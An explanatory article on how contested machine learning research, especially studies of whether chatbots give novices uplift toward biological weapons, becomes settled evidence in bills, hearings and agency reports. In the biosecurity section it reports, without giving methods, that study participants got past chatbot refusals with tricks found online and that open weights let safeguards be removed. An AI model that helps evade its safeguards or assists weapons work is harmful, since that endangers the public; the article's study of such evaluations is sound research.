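# How policymakers take up contested machine learning findings as settled evidence

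## How research reaches lawmakers and regulators

Almost everything now called artificial intelligence (AI) relies on machine learning, in which engineers fit programs to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Governments that want to regulate AI depend on research that is young and changes quickly. Much of it first appears as preprints, which are papers posted publicly before, or without, peer review. Legislators and officials have cited such papers in hearings, bills, government reports and legal thresholds, sometimes presenting as fact a result that specialists were still debating.

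Governments had to act on disputed evidence about cigarettes, the climate and dietary fat long before legislatures considered language models. Officials can mistake a weak finding for proof that a technology is dangerous, or the absence of a finding for proof that it is safe.

### Routes into policy

Someone usually has to bring a research paper to a legislature, and the most visible way is testimony. A committee of the United States Congress invites witnesses, who usually submit a written statement, often with footnotes. They then summarise it aloud in a few minutes, leaving out the footnotes, and take questions. The transcript becomes an official document that anyone can cite.

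Research also appears in bills. Many American bills open with a list of "findings", short statements of what the legislature believes to be true, and European Union laws have a comparable preamble of numbered recitals. Committee staff add background analyses. A list of findings leaves little room to express uncertainty, and legislators seldom amend one when the science changes.

Federal agencies ask the public for evidence. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to make a rule must generally publish a draft, invite public comment and consider the comments before it issues the final version. Agencies also issue less formal requests for information before they have a draft. Anyone may respond to either, and no one has to verify the citations before a comment goes into the docket, the public file for that proceeding.

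Legislators who don't want to depend on witnesses and lobbyists can consult researchers who work for the legislature. The Congressional Research Service writes briefings for members of Congress, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology does the same for the British Parliament. Governments also commission expert reports from standing bodies such as the US National Academies, or from specially convened panels such as the one that wrote the International AI Safety Report. People trained to read research papers interpret them for politicians in these briefings and reports, which may not happen in testimony and public comments.

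### How a qualification gets lost

An invented example shows what can happen to a finding on its way to lawmakers and regulators. Suppose four researchers give 60 pharmacy students three dosing exercises. Half the students use a chatbot and half use a reference book, and the chatbot group makes more mistakes in one of the three exercises. The researchers post a preprint and write in the abstract that students at one university made more errors with a chatbot in one exercise out of three, and that the difference may not hold for practising pharmacists.

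Nobody lies as the finding is passed along, but each person drops one qualification. The university's press office turns the finding into "Students make more dosing errors with AI", leaving out the two exercises that showed no difference. A witness who has read the press release tells a committee that people who rely on chatbots make more dosing errors, without specifying students. The committee's staff, citing the witness, write in their report that AI chatbots increase medication errors.

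Meanwhile, a second team has pointed out that the chatbot group had ten minutes less to work, and a third has repeated the exercises with 30 hospital pharmacists and found no difference. The original result is now a *contested finding*, which is a published result whose validity, size or meaning is disputed by competent researchers at the time someone cites it. The committee has presented it as *settled evidence*, which is a finding presented to decision makers as established, with no mention of dispute or limits. A finding presented this way may still be true. Chatbots may well increase medication errors, but the committee did not have good grounds for its sentence.

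If the staff knew about the hospital study and left it out, that was *selective citation*, which means citing studies that support a position and omitting comparable ones that do not. A chatbot company that cited only the hospital study would be doing the same. If the company's lobbyist then argued that the matter was closed because pharmacists had used the product without harm, that would be *premature closure*, which means ending inquiry into a question, in either direction, before the evidence can support an answer. A null result from 30 pharmacists cannot rule out a modest rise in errors.

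*Uptake* occurs when a finding appears in an official document such as a bill, a rule or a hearing record. A *citation chain* is a series of documents that each cite the one before, so a long list of references may rest on a single original study, as the committee's report rests on a study of 60 students.

### What people use research for

A citation in a government report shows that someone found a paper worth mentioning, but not much about why. In a 1979 essay, *The many meanings of research utilization*, the American sociologist Carol Weiss listed seven meanings of "using" research, which later writers usually reduce to three. In instrumental use, a finding bears directly on a decision, as when an agency reads a trial and changes a dose limit. In conceptual use, which is slower and harder to see, officials pick up an idea from years of reading, conversation and news coverage, and come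 to think differently about a problem without being able to name a study that changed their minds. In political use, people cite research to argue for a position they already hold.

Weiss did not think political use was improper in itself. Someone who argues for a policy is entitled to cite good evidence for it. Political use becomes a problem when only one side has the evidence or when the advocate misdescribes it. Because political use produces many citations and conceptual use hardly any, citation counts probably overstate how much of policymakers' use of research is political.

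In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished the roles experts can take by how each affects the decision maker's range of choice. An issue advocate tries to narrow that range by arguing for one policy, while an honest broker tries to widen or at least clarify it by setting out the options and what the evidence implies for each. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions without taking a position on which policy to choose. Pielke worried most about disguised advocates, who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Hearings encourage this because committees introduce witnesses as experts regardless of what they have come to argue for.

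### Authority made out of citations

A claim can come to look established through citation alone, with little new evidence behind it. The best-known demonstration comes from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced every citation bearing on the belief that beta amyloid, a protein familiar from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He found 242 papers that discussed this belief and 675 citations among them.

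Four papers with original data supported the belief, but all came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in all. Of these patients, 28 had no affected fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, in biopsies that typically contain thousands. Nobody had rebutted the critical data, yet 94% of later citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones and only 6% to the six critical ones.

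Much of the claim's support spread through review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to the next, and found that 63% of them ran through a single review that contained no new data. The total of 220,553 supportive paths exaggerates the amount of support, because paths multiply whenever a new paper cites an old one. Between 1996 and 2007 they grew 777-fold, while supportive citations grew sevenfold. But the paths were still concentrated, and a newcomer who began with the reviews would have had little chance of finding the contrary results.

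Greenberg named the ways citations went wrong, and several apply directly to policy documents. *Citation transmutation* turns a hypothesis into a fact by citation alone. One group had written that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited that group's paper when stating as fact that the deposits come first. *Citation diversion* means citing a paper for something other than what it reported. One team had found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, but three later papers cited that team as confirming the belief. A *dead end citation* leads to a paper that doesn't address the claim.

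To see how much the lopsided citing mattered, Greenberg simulated the network as if every author who cited support for the belief had also cited the critical results available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities. Greenberg also obtained nine research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found biased or invented support for the belief in eight. This part of the study is the closest to policy, since the proposals used the claim to ask for public money.

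Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true, and a single case, chosen by a specialist who thought it important, cannot show how often this happens. Other researchers have found milder versions elsewhere. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, a study of research on a chemical used in plastics, found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced often-repeated figures about farming and water through thousands of documents, looking for citation paths that end in a source that either doesn't make the claim or gives no citation for it. Researchers have mapped citations in a similar way for dietary salt. The bias in the bisphenol A literature is much smaller than the near-total neglect that Greenberg documented, and is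 probably more typical.

### What official documents cite

Most policy documents cite no research. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined 17.5 million of them in Overton, a commercial index of material from governments, think tanks and international bodies. They found references to scholarly work in 7.7% and to other policy documents in 10.6%. Policy documents are thus more likely to cite each other than to cite research, which gives citation chains many opportunities to form.

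In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) checked 18.3 million journal and conference publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them by June 2020. The share was about 12% for the social sciences and humanities but 0.93% for mathematics and computer science. Policy authors favoured review articles. They were also slow to cite new research, having cited 6.47% of the papers from 2010 but only 0.78% of those from 2019.

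The usual ways of counting policy citations are likely to miss many machine learning papers. By Fang and colleagues' numbers, governments are less likely to cite a new machine learning paper than almost any other research, but the study counted only publications in the Web of Science, a database of journals and conference proceedings, so it excluded papers that existed only as preprints. Overton finds scholarly references by looking them up in Crossref, a registry that publishers use, so it probably misses many papers on arXiv, the server where machine learning researchers post most of their preprints.

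Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, used the same index to study whether American politicians of different parties use the same science. They examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees, sorted by the party in control, and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. Both sides cited only 5 to 6% of the papers that appeared in these documents.

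The 5% figure is low partly because most papers in the data have only one policy citation, so they cannot have support from both parties. When Furnas and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, keeping the totals for each party and paper, only 12 to 13% of papers had citations under both parties. A fairer test uses papers with at least two policy citations. In Congress, 31.1% of those had citations under both parties, compared with 58.7% expected by chance. Among think tanks, the share was 20.5%, compared with 50.6%. The overlap is therefore roughly half of what one would expect if partisanship made no difference. That gap is large, but much smaller than the 5% figure alone suggests.

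The gap remained when the team compared pairs of documents with nearly identical titles, so it isn't fully explained by Democrats and Republicans working on different problems. In one pair, on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited research on how a higher minimum changes the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited research almost entirely on jobs. Together they cited 62 papers, only one of which appeared in both documents. Even if every footnote is accurate, a legislator who read only one of the documents would come away thinking that the research pointed one way.

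Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were also nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely as those from right-leaning ones. Differences in trust may be part of the reason. In a survey of about 3,500 staffers, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals, 96.0% of Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7% of Republicans. However, the citation data end in 2021, before AI became a regular subject of legislation, and it is still unclear whether the same divide applies to AI research.

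### Comments on AI rules

For AI, the fullest count so far concerns public comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". From 208 results they picked 40 dockets at 10 agencies that dealt closely with AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664, after removing 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, as well as near-copies from letter-writing campaigns and a few other kinds of file.

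The researchers used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses a citation or reports a false one, was between 0.81 and 0.86 depending on the citation style, so the individual counts are approximate. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government material and websites. They also looked up whether each research article had passed peer review by the day the comment was submitted, so an article that a journal accepted a month later still counts as a preprint.

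By that test, 1,867 of the 4,451 citations to research articles, or 41.9%, went to preprints. Citing preprints was common among all types of commenter, with shares ranging from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, and the differences between types faded once the researchers allowed for comment length and individual organisations' habits. Furnas and colleagues found that preprints made up only about 1 to 3% of the papers cited by one side alone. Their data cover every field and an earlier period, so the two results do not conflict, but the gap suggests how unusual AI is.

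The comments cited 921 preprints, and 401 of those (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, report an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints eventually get through peer review. Tran and colleagues suggest that their own figure is lower mostly because many of the preprints are recent. The 43.5% can only rise, and it does not mean that the rest failed peer review. Peer review is also a modest filter, and Tran and colleagues say they do not treat it as a measure of quality.

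At equal length, comments from universities and civil society organisations contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. Companies mostly cited websites. This is the opposite of what one theory of regulatory capture predicts, which is that companies win by overwhelming agencies with technical material. However, trade associations cited laws and government documents heavily, so companies may rely on their associations to cite sources. Companies also reach officials in ways that dockets don't record, such as lobbying.

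A small number of organisations from several sectors made most of the self-citations. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5% of universities', although the business figure is based on only 117 citations. An agency that finds the same claim in several comments would benefit from checking whether one organisation wrote both the comments and the paper.

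Tran and colleagues go further and assign Pielke's roles, treating civil society groups as honest brokers, because they cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates. This is the weakest step in the study, because Pielke's distinction depends on whether an expert widens or narrows the choice of policies, and the researchers did not record which policies a comment supported. A group that wants a particular law can cite many sources that all support it, and researchers writing about beta amyloid also cited heavily. Tran and colleagues partly concede this when they call their measures indicators of capacity rather than direct measures of a role.

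The study also does not measure any effect on regulators. Many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a rule to compare the comments with, and the researchers did not look at what commenters used each citation to argue. Evidence from other fields is mixed. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Alexander Love, who analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that when agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of cases. Love suggests that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court. A preprint that appears in a docket, or even in an agency's reply, may therefore have had no influence on regulators.

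### A count of policy documents that was something else

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* also contains a small example of what it studies. Tran and colleagues write that their 41.9% figure tracks "nearly identically" with a finding by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne that the citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. If that were true, preprints would have gone from rarely to routinely cited in these documents within a decade.

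Suh and Byrne's 40% figure appears to describe academic articles about AI policy, unless they switched to a different kind of source after an earlier version of the study. In that version, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched the Web of Science for publications with the keywords "AI" and "policy" and counted those that cited at least one arXiv preprint. They state that they did not focus on official policy documents or government publications.

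The two percentages also measure different things, so their near-match is a coincidence. Tran and colleagues report the share of research citations that go to preprints, while Suh and colleagues report the share of articles with at least one preprint in the reference list. In the second measure, an article with a single preprint among 80 references counts in full.

Suh and colleagues' findings are still of some interest but need to be read with caution. In their tables, the American share rose from 2.78% in 2015 to 50.37% in 2023, then fell to 37.78% in 2024, while the European share rose from 4.84% in 2015 to 38.43% in 2024. Their text, however, puts Europe at 48.1% for 2024. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports a lower peak across long-established journals, of nearly one article in five in 2021. Part of the difference may come from the search terms.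 In machine learning, a "policy" is also the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions, so a search for "AI" and "policy" probably includes engineering papers that have nothing to do with government and routinely cite arXiv.

Tran and colleagues make a similar slip with the partisan figure. They cite Furnas and colleagues for the finding that only 5% of papers drew citations from both sides, but leave out that chance would have produced 12 to 13%. Neither slip affects their own results, and careful people make such slips when they summarise a paper in a sentence. But an official who relied on *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* for either number would repeat the mistake while citing a respectable source.

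### Who testifies, and what senators repeat

The choice of witnesses affects which research lawmakers hear about at a hearing. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and gives the count as ten of sixteen. The appendix, however, lists 21 witnesses. Eight have a current industry post as their only label, and thirteen have some present or past tie to the industry; the rest are academics, media executives and one state official. Industry was certainly the largest group, but "overwhelmingly" is a stretch, and it depends on whether one counts as industry people like the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach labels both academic and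 industry, or a former OpenAI employee who came to criticise the company.

Leach noticed that witnesses often qualified their claims and that senators often restated them without the qualifications. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, but added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as the first example. Witnesses also gave some numbers with little support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators that AI with general human abilities would be worth at least $14 quadrillion if researchers managed to build it. According to Leach, he did not explain in the hearing where the estimate came from.

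Leach illustrates the pattern with a handful of passages and does not count how often it occurred, or how often a senator kept the caveat. The transcripts also don't show whether Blumenthal had Altman's remark in mind, since the hope that AI will cure cancer was common in newspapers that year. These were also forecasts about a technology, not results from a study. With a study result, one can compare the paper with the transcript to see who left out which words.

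## Chatbots and biological weapons: a classroom exercise in Senate documents

In June 2023 a small group, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint about whether chatbots could help an amateur start a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons, and large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots. Twenty months later a senator's office cited the exercise in a press release for a bill.

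Students and instructors with no graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four. Each group used one shared computer to question GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's best model, and several other chatbots. They asked how someone might plan a pandemic and obtain a virus to cause it. The chatbots named viruses that specialists already worried about, pointed to published methods and suggested where an unskilled person could find help. Two groups sometimes had their questions refused and got around the refusals with tricks they found online, while the third group had no refusals. After an hour the groups reported what they had learned, and Soice and colleagues wrote the paper from those reports.

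The exercise is fair evidence that chatbots in 2023 would discuss the subject with amateurs and that their safeguards were weak. It can't show that chatbots made the information easier to get, because no group tried the same task with only a search engine. Students in all three groups could also search the web on their own devices, so their results may not have come from the chatbots alone. They had heard experts talk about biological risks beforehand, so they may have known better than most amateurs what to ask.

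Soice and colleagues admitted much of this. In a methods section at the end, they called the work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". In the body, they wrote that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They left both statements out of the abstract, where they forecast that LLMs "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" as soon as someone credibly identifies such agents. They therefore dropped the first qualification themselves, whereas a press office did so in the invented pharmacy example.

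Journalists went further. The Decoder headlined its report *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, although the chatbots had only answered questions. The writer also credited the study to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", apparently because MIT is in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### Two studies in a press release

On 18 July 2023, Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced two bills that would direct the health department to assess the risk of AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons and to prepare for it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2023) cited "increasing warnings" to justify the bills but named no study.

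The senators reintroduced one of the bills on 11 February 2025. In *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), the Office of Senator Ted Budd added a background section that cited two studies without naming their authors or titles. Budd's staff described one as "a 2019 study published in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence", which had found that AI could quickly design highly toxic compounds. The other was a study by MIT students, for which they gave no date.

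The first is almost certainly *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* by Urbina et al., and the release has the wrong year. The journal published the article in 2022, in its fourth volume. Two of the four authors work for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which uses AI to look for new medicines. For a Swiss conference on weapons threats, they set the company's software to look for harmful molecules.

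The result was a three-page article. In *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Scientific American called it a peer-reviewed commentary. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a thought experiment had become a "computational proof". Someone would still have to make the molecules and test whether they behaved as the software predicted. Within weeks, von Csefalvay objected in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents without AI's help.

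The wrong year suggests that whoever wrote the line did not check the article, and a colleague searching for a 2019 study would not have found this one. The error doesn't affect Urbina and colleagues' findings. The release also groups the company's drug-discovery software and a general chatbot together as AI, although they raise different worries. The software may propose new substances, while the chatbot may explain old ones to more people.

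The staff seem to have based their account of the MIT exercise on the summary sentence under the abstract, where Soice and colleagues wrote that AI "threatens to allow people without laboratory training to identify, acquire, and release viruses". The staff wrote in the release that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses highlighted as pandemic threats". They changed a threat to an ability, and the students' search for information to the development of a virus. The release doesn't mention that the exercise lasted an hour, involved at most a dozen people and had no comparison group.

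Budd's staff did hedge at the end of the passage, writing that the two papers "suggest that there is a potential" for such weapons. The bill would only require the health department to write a strategy, and a weak study can be reason enough to look into a danger. More seriously, the passage omitted two controlled studies, both a year old by then, that had found no statistically significant advantage for people with chatbots. If the staff knew about these studies, they cited selectively.

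The two releases look more like what Weiss called political use than instrumental use. The senators had the bills before their offices cited any study, and Budd's own statement is almost the same in both years. But both papers were already public in July 2023 and may have been among the "increasing warnings", so one can't tell from the releases how much the research shaped the senators' thinking.

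### Testimony from an unpublished study

A week after the senators introduced the first bills, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, testified before the Judiciary subcommittee whose hearings Leach studied. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said the company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying LLMs and the misuse of biology. They had asked whether AI systems could supply knowledge that an attacker would not find "on Google or in textbooks". Amodei reported that the systems of the day could fill in some of the missing steps, "but incompletely and unreliably".

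Unlike several of the claims Leach describes, this one kept its qualification. The Washington Times (2023) quoted the qualification from the spoken testimony, although the reporter also called the testimony a "dire warning". Senators had no way to check the finding, because Amodei described the work "at a very coarse level of detail" and did not give the number of participants, the tasks or the results of any comparison group. He offered private briefings to any senator who wanted one and said that officials who had already been briefed found the results "disquieting", but this described their reaction rather than the evidence.

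Amodei's forecast attracted more attention than the finding. He predicted that within two to three years there would be a substantial risk of AI systems filling in all the missing pieces, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. He called this "a straightforward extrapolation" and based it on growth in the number and speed of chips and in the efficiency of algorithms. Those trends were good reasons to expect more capable models, and models did become much more capable. But the trends could not show how capable a model must be before it makes a difference to a person in a laboratory.

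He also told the subcommittee that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy, and asked Congress to fund research on measurement. That was sound advice whether or not his forecast was right. But a senator who remembered only the forecast would have come away with a predicted date for a danger that only the company and the officials it had briefed could assess.

### Following the footnotes

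Researchers who write for policymakers used both the exercise and the testimony. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, is about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and remove its safeguards. Seger and colleagues argued that some models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first, partly because they might help people develop biological weapons.

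Late in 2023 a pseudonymous critic looked up every citation on biological risk in that paper. The critic held that useful evidence must show both that an LLM provides information people can't easily get elsewhere and that the lack of that information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty lies in the laboratory work, better explanations add little danger.

According to the critic, none of the references met these conditions. Some were background on AI systems for chemistry, to which specialists had attached many expert tools. Others led to company documents, including an Anthropic blog post that mentioned more than 150 hours of expert testing, and to a newspaper report of Amodei's testimony. The critic counted the blog post and the newspaper report as the same unpublished judgement. One of the two remaining papers, an overview by Jonas Sandbrink, contained no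 experiment, called the risks "still largely speculative" and cited the MIT exercise. The other was the MIT exercise itself, which Seger and colleagues had cited twice.

So every scientific reference that led to an actual experiment led to the same classroom exercise. Greenberg mapped the same pattern, on a far larger scale, for beta amyloid. Other authors have since repeated it. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, a proposal for further research, cites Soice and colleagues for the finding that AI assistance can improve attempts to plan attacks. To find an improvement, a study must also measure what people manage without the assistance.

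The critic also examined a second experiment by an overlapping team. Anjali Gopal and colleagues described it in a 2023 preprint on whether publishing model weights would help people obtain pandemic viruses. People with some training in biology questioned two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, the ordinary one and one without safeguards. They learned several but not all of the steps towards obtaining a dangerous virus. Like the first experiment, this one had no group with only a search engine. One author joined the discussion that followed and agreed that some of the criticisms were justified.

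Several people defended Seger and colleagues by pointing out that the paper's recommendations concerned future models. A footnote reads, "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". The critic had also described the paper as an argument for a ban, whereas Seger and colleagues asked developers to assess each model and hold it back if the risks outweighed the benefits. Both corrections are fair, but they don't explain why the paper needed the MIT exercise. The argument for testing future models doesn't require an experiment on the chatbots of 2023, and citing one makes the argument look more empirical than it is.

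An employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation with which Soice and one co-author were affiliated, pointed out that people in this field sometimes hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, because a convincing example of how an amateur could make a weapon would also be instructions for making one. The public papers may therefore be weaker than the case that persuaded their authors. The employee conceded that if someone misreads a secret example, nobody outside can correct the mistake. The critic replied that people who ask for laws based on secret evidence should reason with special care in what they do publish, and should pay sceptics to work with them.

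A controlled trial can partly solve this problem by reporting how many people succeeded with and without a chatbot, while leaving out how they did it. RAND, an American research organisation, was already working on one by the time of this exchange.

### The first controlled trials and "no uplift"

*Uplift* means how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. RAND and OpenAI each published a trial of it in January 2024, using models from 2023. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares both trials with the MIT exercise. RAND divided 45 participants with varied knowledge of biology and LLMs into teams, and randomly assigned each team either the internet alone or the internet plus an LLM. Experts scored the teams' plans for an attack. The teams with an LLM did not score significantly higher.

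To test GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the accuracy of the biologists' answers rose by 0.88 on a ten-point scale, and that of the students' answers rose by 0.25. Neither rise was statistically significant. With so few participants, differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance, though this does not show that the model had no effect. The RAND teams had used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, while OpenAI gave participants a research version with fewer safeguards.

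Officials soon began to state the result more strongly. That same month, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, concluded that "LLMs do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon". Most readers will take "significantly" here to mean "much", but in a report on a trial it refers to whether a difference could plausibly be due to chance.

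In July 2024 the US commerce department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report handled the evidence on open-weight models both well and badly. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA wrote in the summary that the evidence was "not sufficient" to show either that the government should restrict such models or that it never should. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence before acting. It also warned that, without better monitoring, proof of a danger might emerge only after developers had released the model.

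The chapter on weapons, *Public Safety*, is less careful. NTIA stated, "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks". The footnote to that sentence gives a counterexample, Google's protein-folding system AlphaFold, and cites no trial. A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA had written, citing RAND, that the difference between open models and other sources of information "remains unclear". The chapter cites that one RAND trial in five footnotes. An advocate could therefore quote the chapter to argue either that uplift is unknown or that it does not exist.

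Peppin and colleagues did something similar, but with more caveats. They called the research "nascent" and left open what future LLMs might do, but concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. They wrote above their table of trials that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase, but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's Claude 3 result as unclear. The newest model in the table dates from early 2024, and the paper appeared at a conference in June 2025. Four of the 13 authors work for Cohere or Mistral, companies that build language models and would have to comply with any testing rules. Officials who cite the paper should know about these affiliations, though they don't make the authors wrong.

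RAND later published an essay by Brent and McKelvey (2025), *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which argued that flawed assessments had created a false sense of security. Many experts are reassured by the belief that making such weapons takes tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey think that LLMs can put much of it into words, and reported that three models from 2024 had given accurate guidance on a difficult virology task. Their essay has the same weakness as the MIT exercise, because dialogues with a model do not show whether a novice could follow the guidance or what the same user would have managed without it. Answering those questions would require testing novices in a laboratory.

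### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to have internet access and 77 to have internet access plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

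The participants attempted five standard tasks with low-risk materials. Three of these, the core sequence, stood in for the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from LLMs greatly lowering the success rate to LLMs raising it to 2.6 times the rate without them.

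The LLM group usually did a little better on individual tasks. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports that this group was ahead in four of the five tasks. In one of them, growing human cells, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among the 128 who attended almost every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that 21 of them were each completed by a larger share of the LLM group than of the internet group. Active Site's summary gives this figure as 16 of 17. Pooling the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

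The trial is by far the best evidence yet on novices doing laboratory work, but it was too small. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, and outside experts had also expected far more success than occurred. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon, because the laboratory was fully equipped and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project.

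Over the eight weeks, participants with LLMs came to see them as less useful, while participants without them came to see them as more useful. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. These results fit the older view of tacit knowledge better than Brent and McKelvey's, at least for 2025 models, which often gave novices wrong answers on the task involving DNA sequences.

The trial also bears on Amodei's forecast, because it began a month before the forecast's two-year mark. Average novices with the leading models of the time still rarely completed the core tasks, and did so no more often than people with a search engine. This counts against the early end of the forecast but doesn't settle the matter, because the forecast ran for another year and concerned attackers, who may be more skilled or persistent than volunteers recruited through advertisements.

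### Answers on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month, found a large effect. "In silico" means on a computer. Participants answered difficult biology questions or wrote code, and did no laboratory work. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy and answered many written questions, some with LLMs and some without. Another 47 had a technical background and mostly did one coding task each.

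In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that novices with LLMs were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio, which is the ratio of right to wrong answers in one group divided by the same ratio in the other. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is a big improvement but still leaves most answers wrong. Novices with LLMs beat biologists without them on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The models working alone often beat both groups, so the novices were probably not making full use of them.

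The abstract departs further from the results on a second number. Zhang and colleagues write there that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting around safeguards, but in the body they write that 89.6% gave *no indication* of difficulty. Not mentioning difficulty is different from reporting little of it, so a legislator who repeats the abstract will cite a survey answer that participants never gave. The figure is still consistent with what the MIT students found in 2023, but it is weaker evidence than the abstract suggests.

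The two trials of 2026 are consistent with each other. LLMs helped novices a great deal with answering questions on a computer and much less, if at all, with finishing laboratory work. One exception on the computer was a long virology task in which both groups received the key scientific paper, and the group with LLMs did no better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the models' advantage lies in finding the right literature, which the researchers had already done for both groups in this task. They still conclude that LLMs may be lowering one of the main barriers to biological weapons, but their study can support that claim only for work done on a computer.

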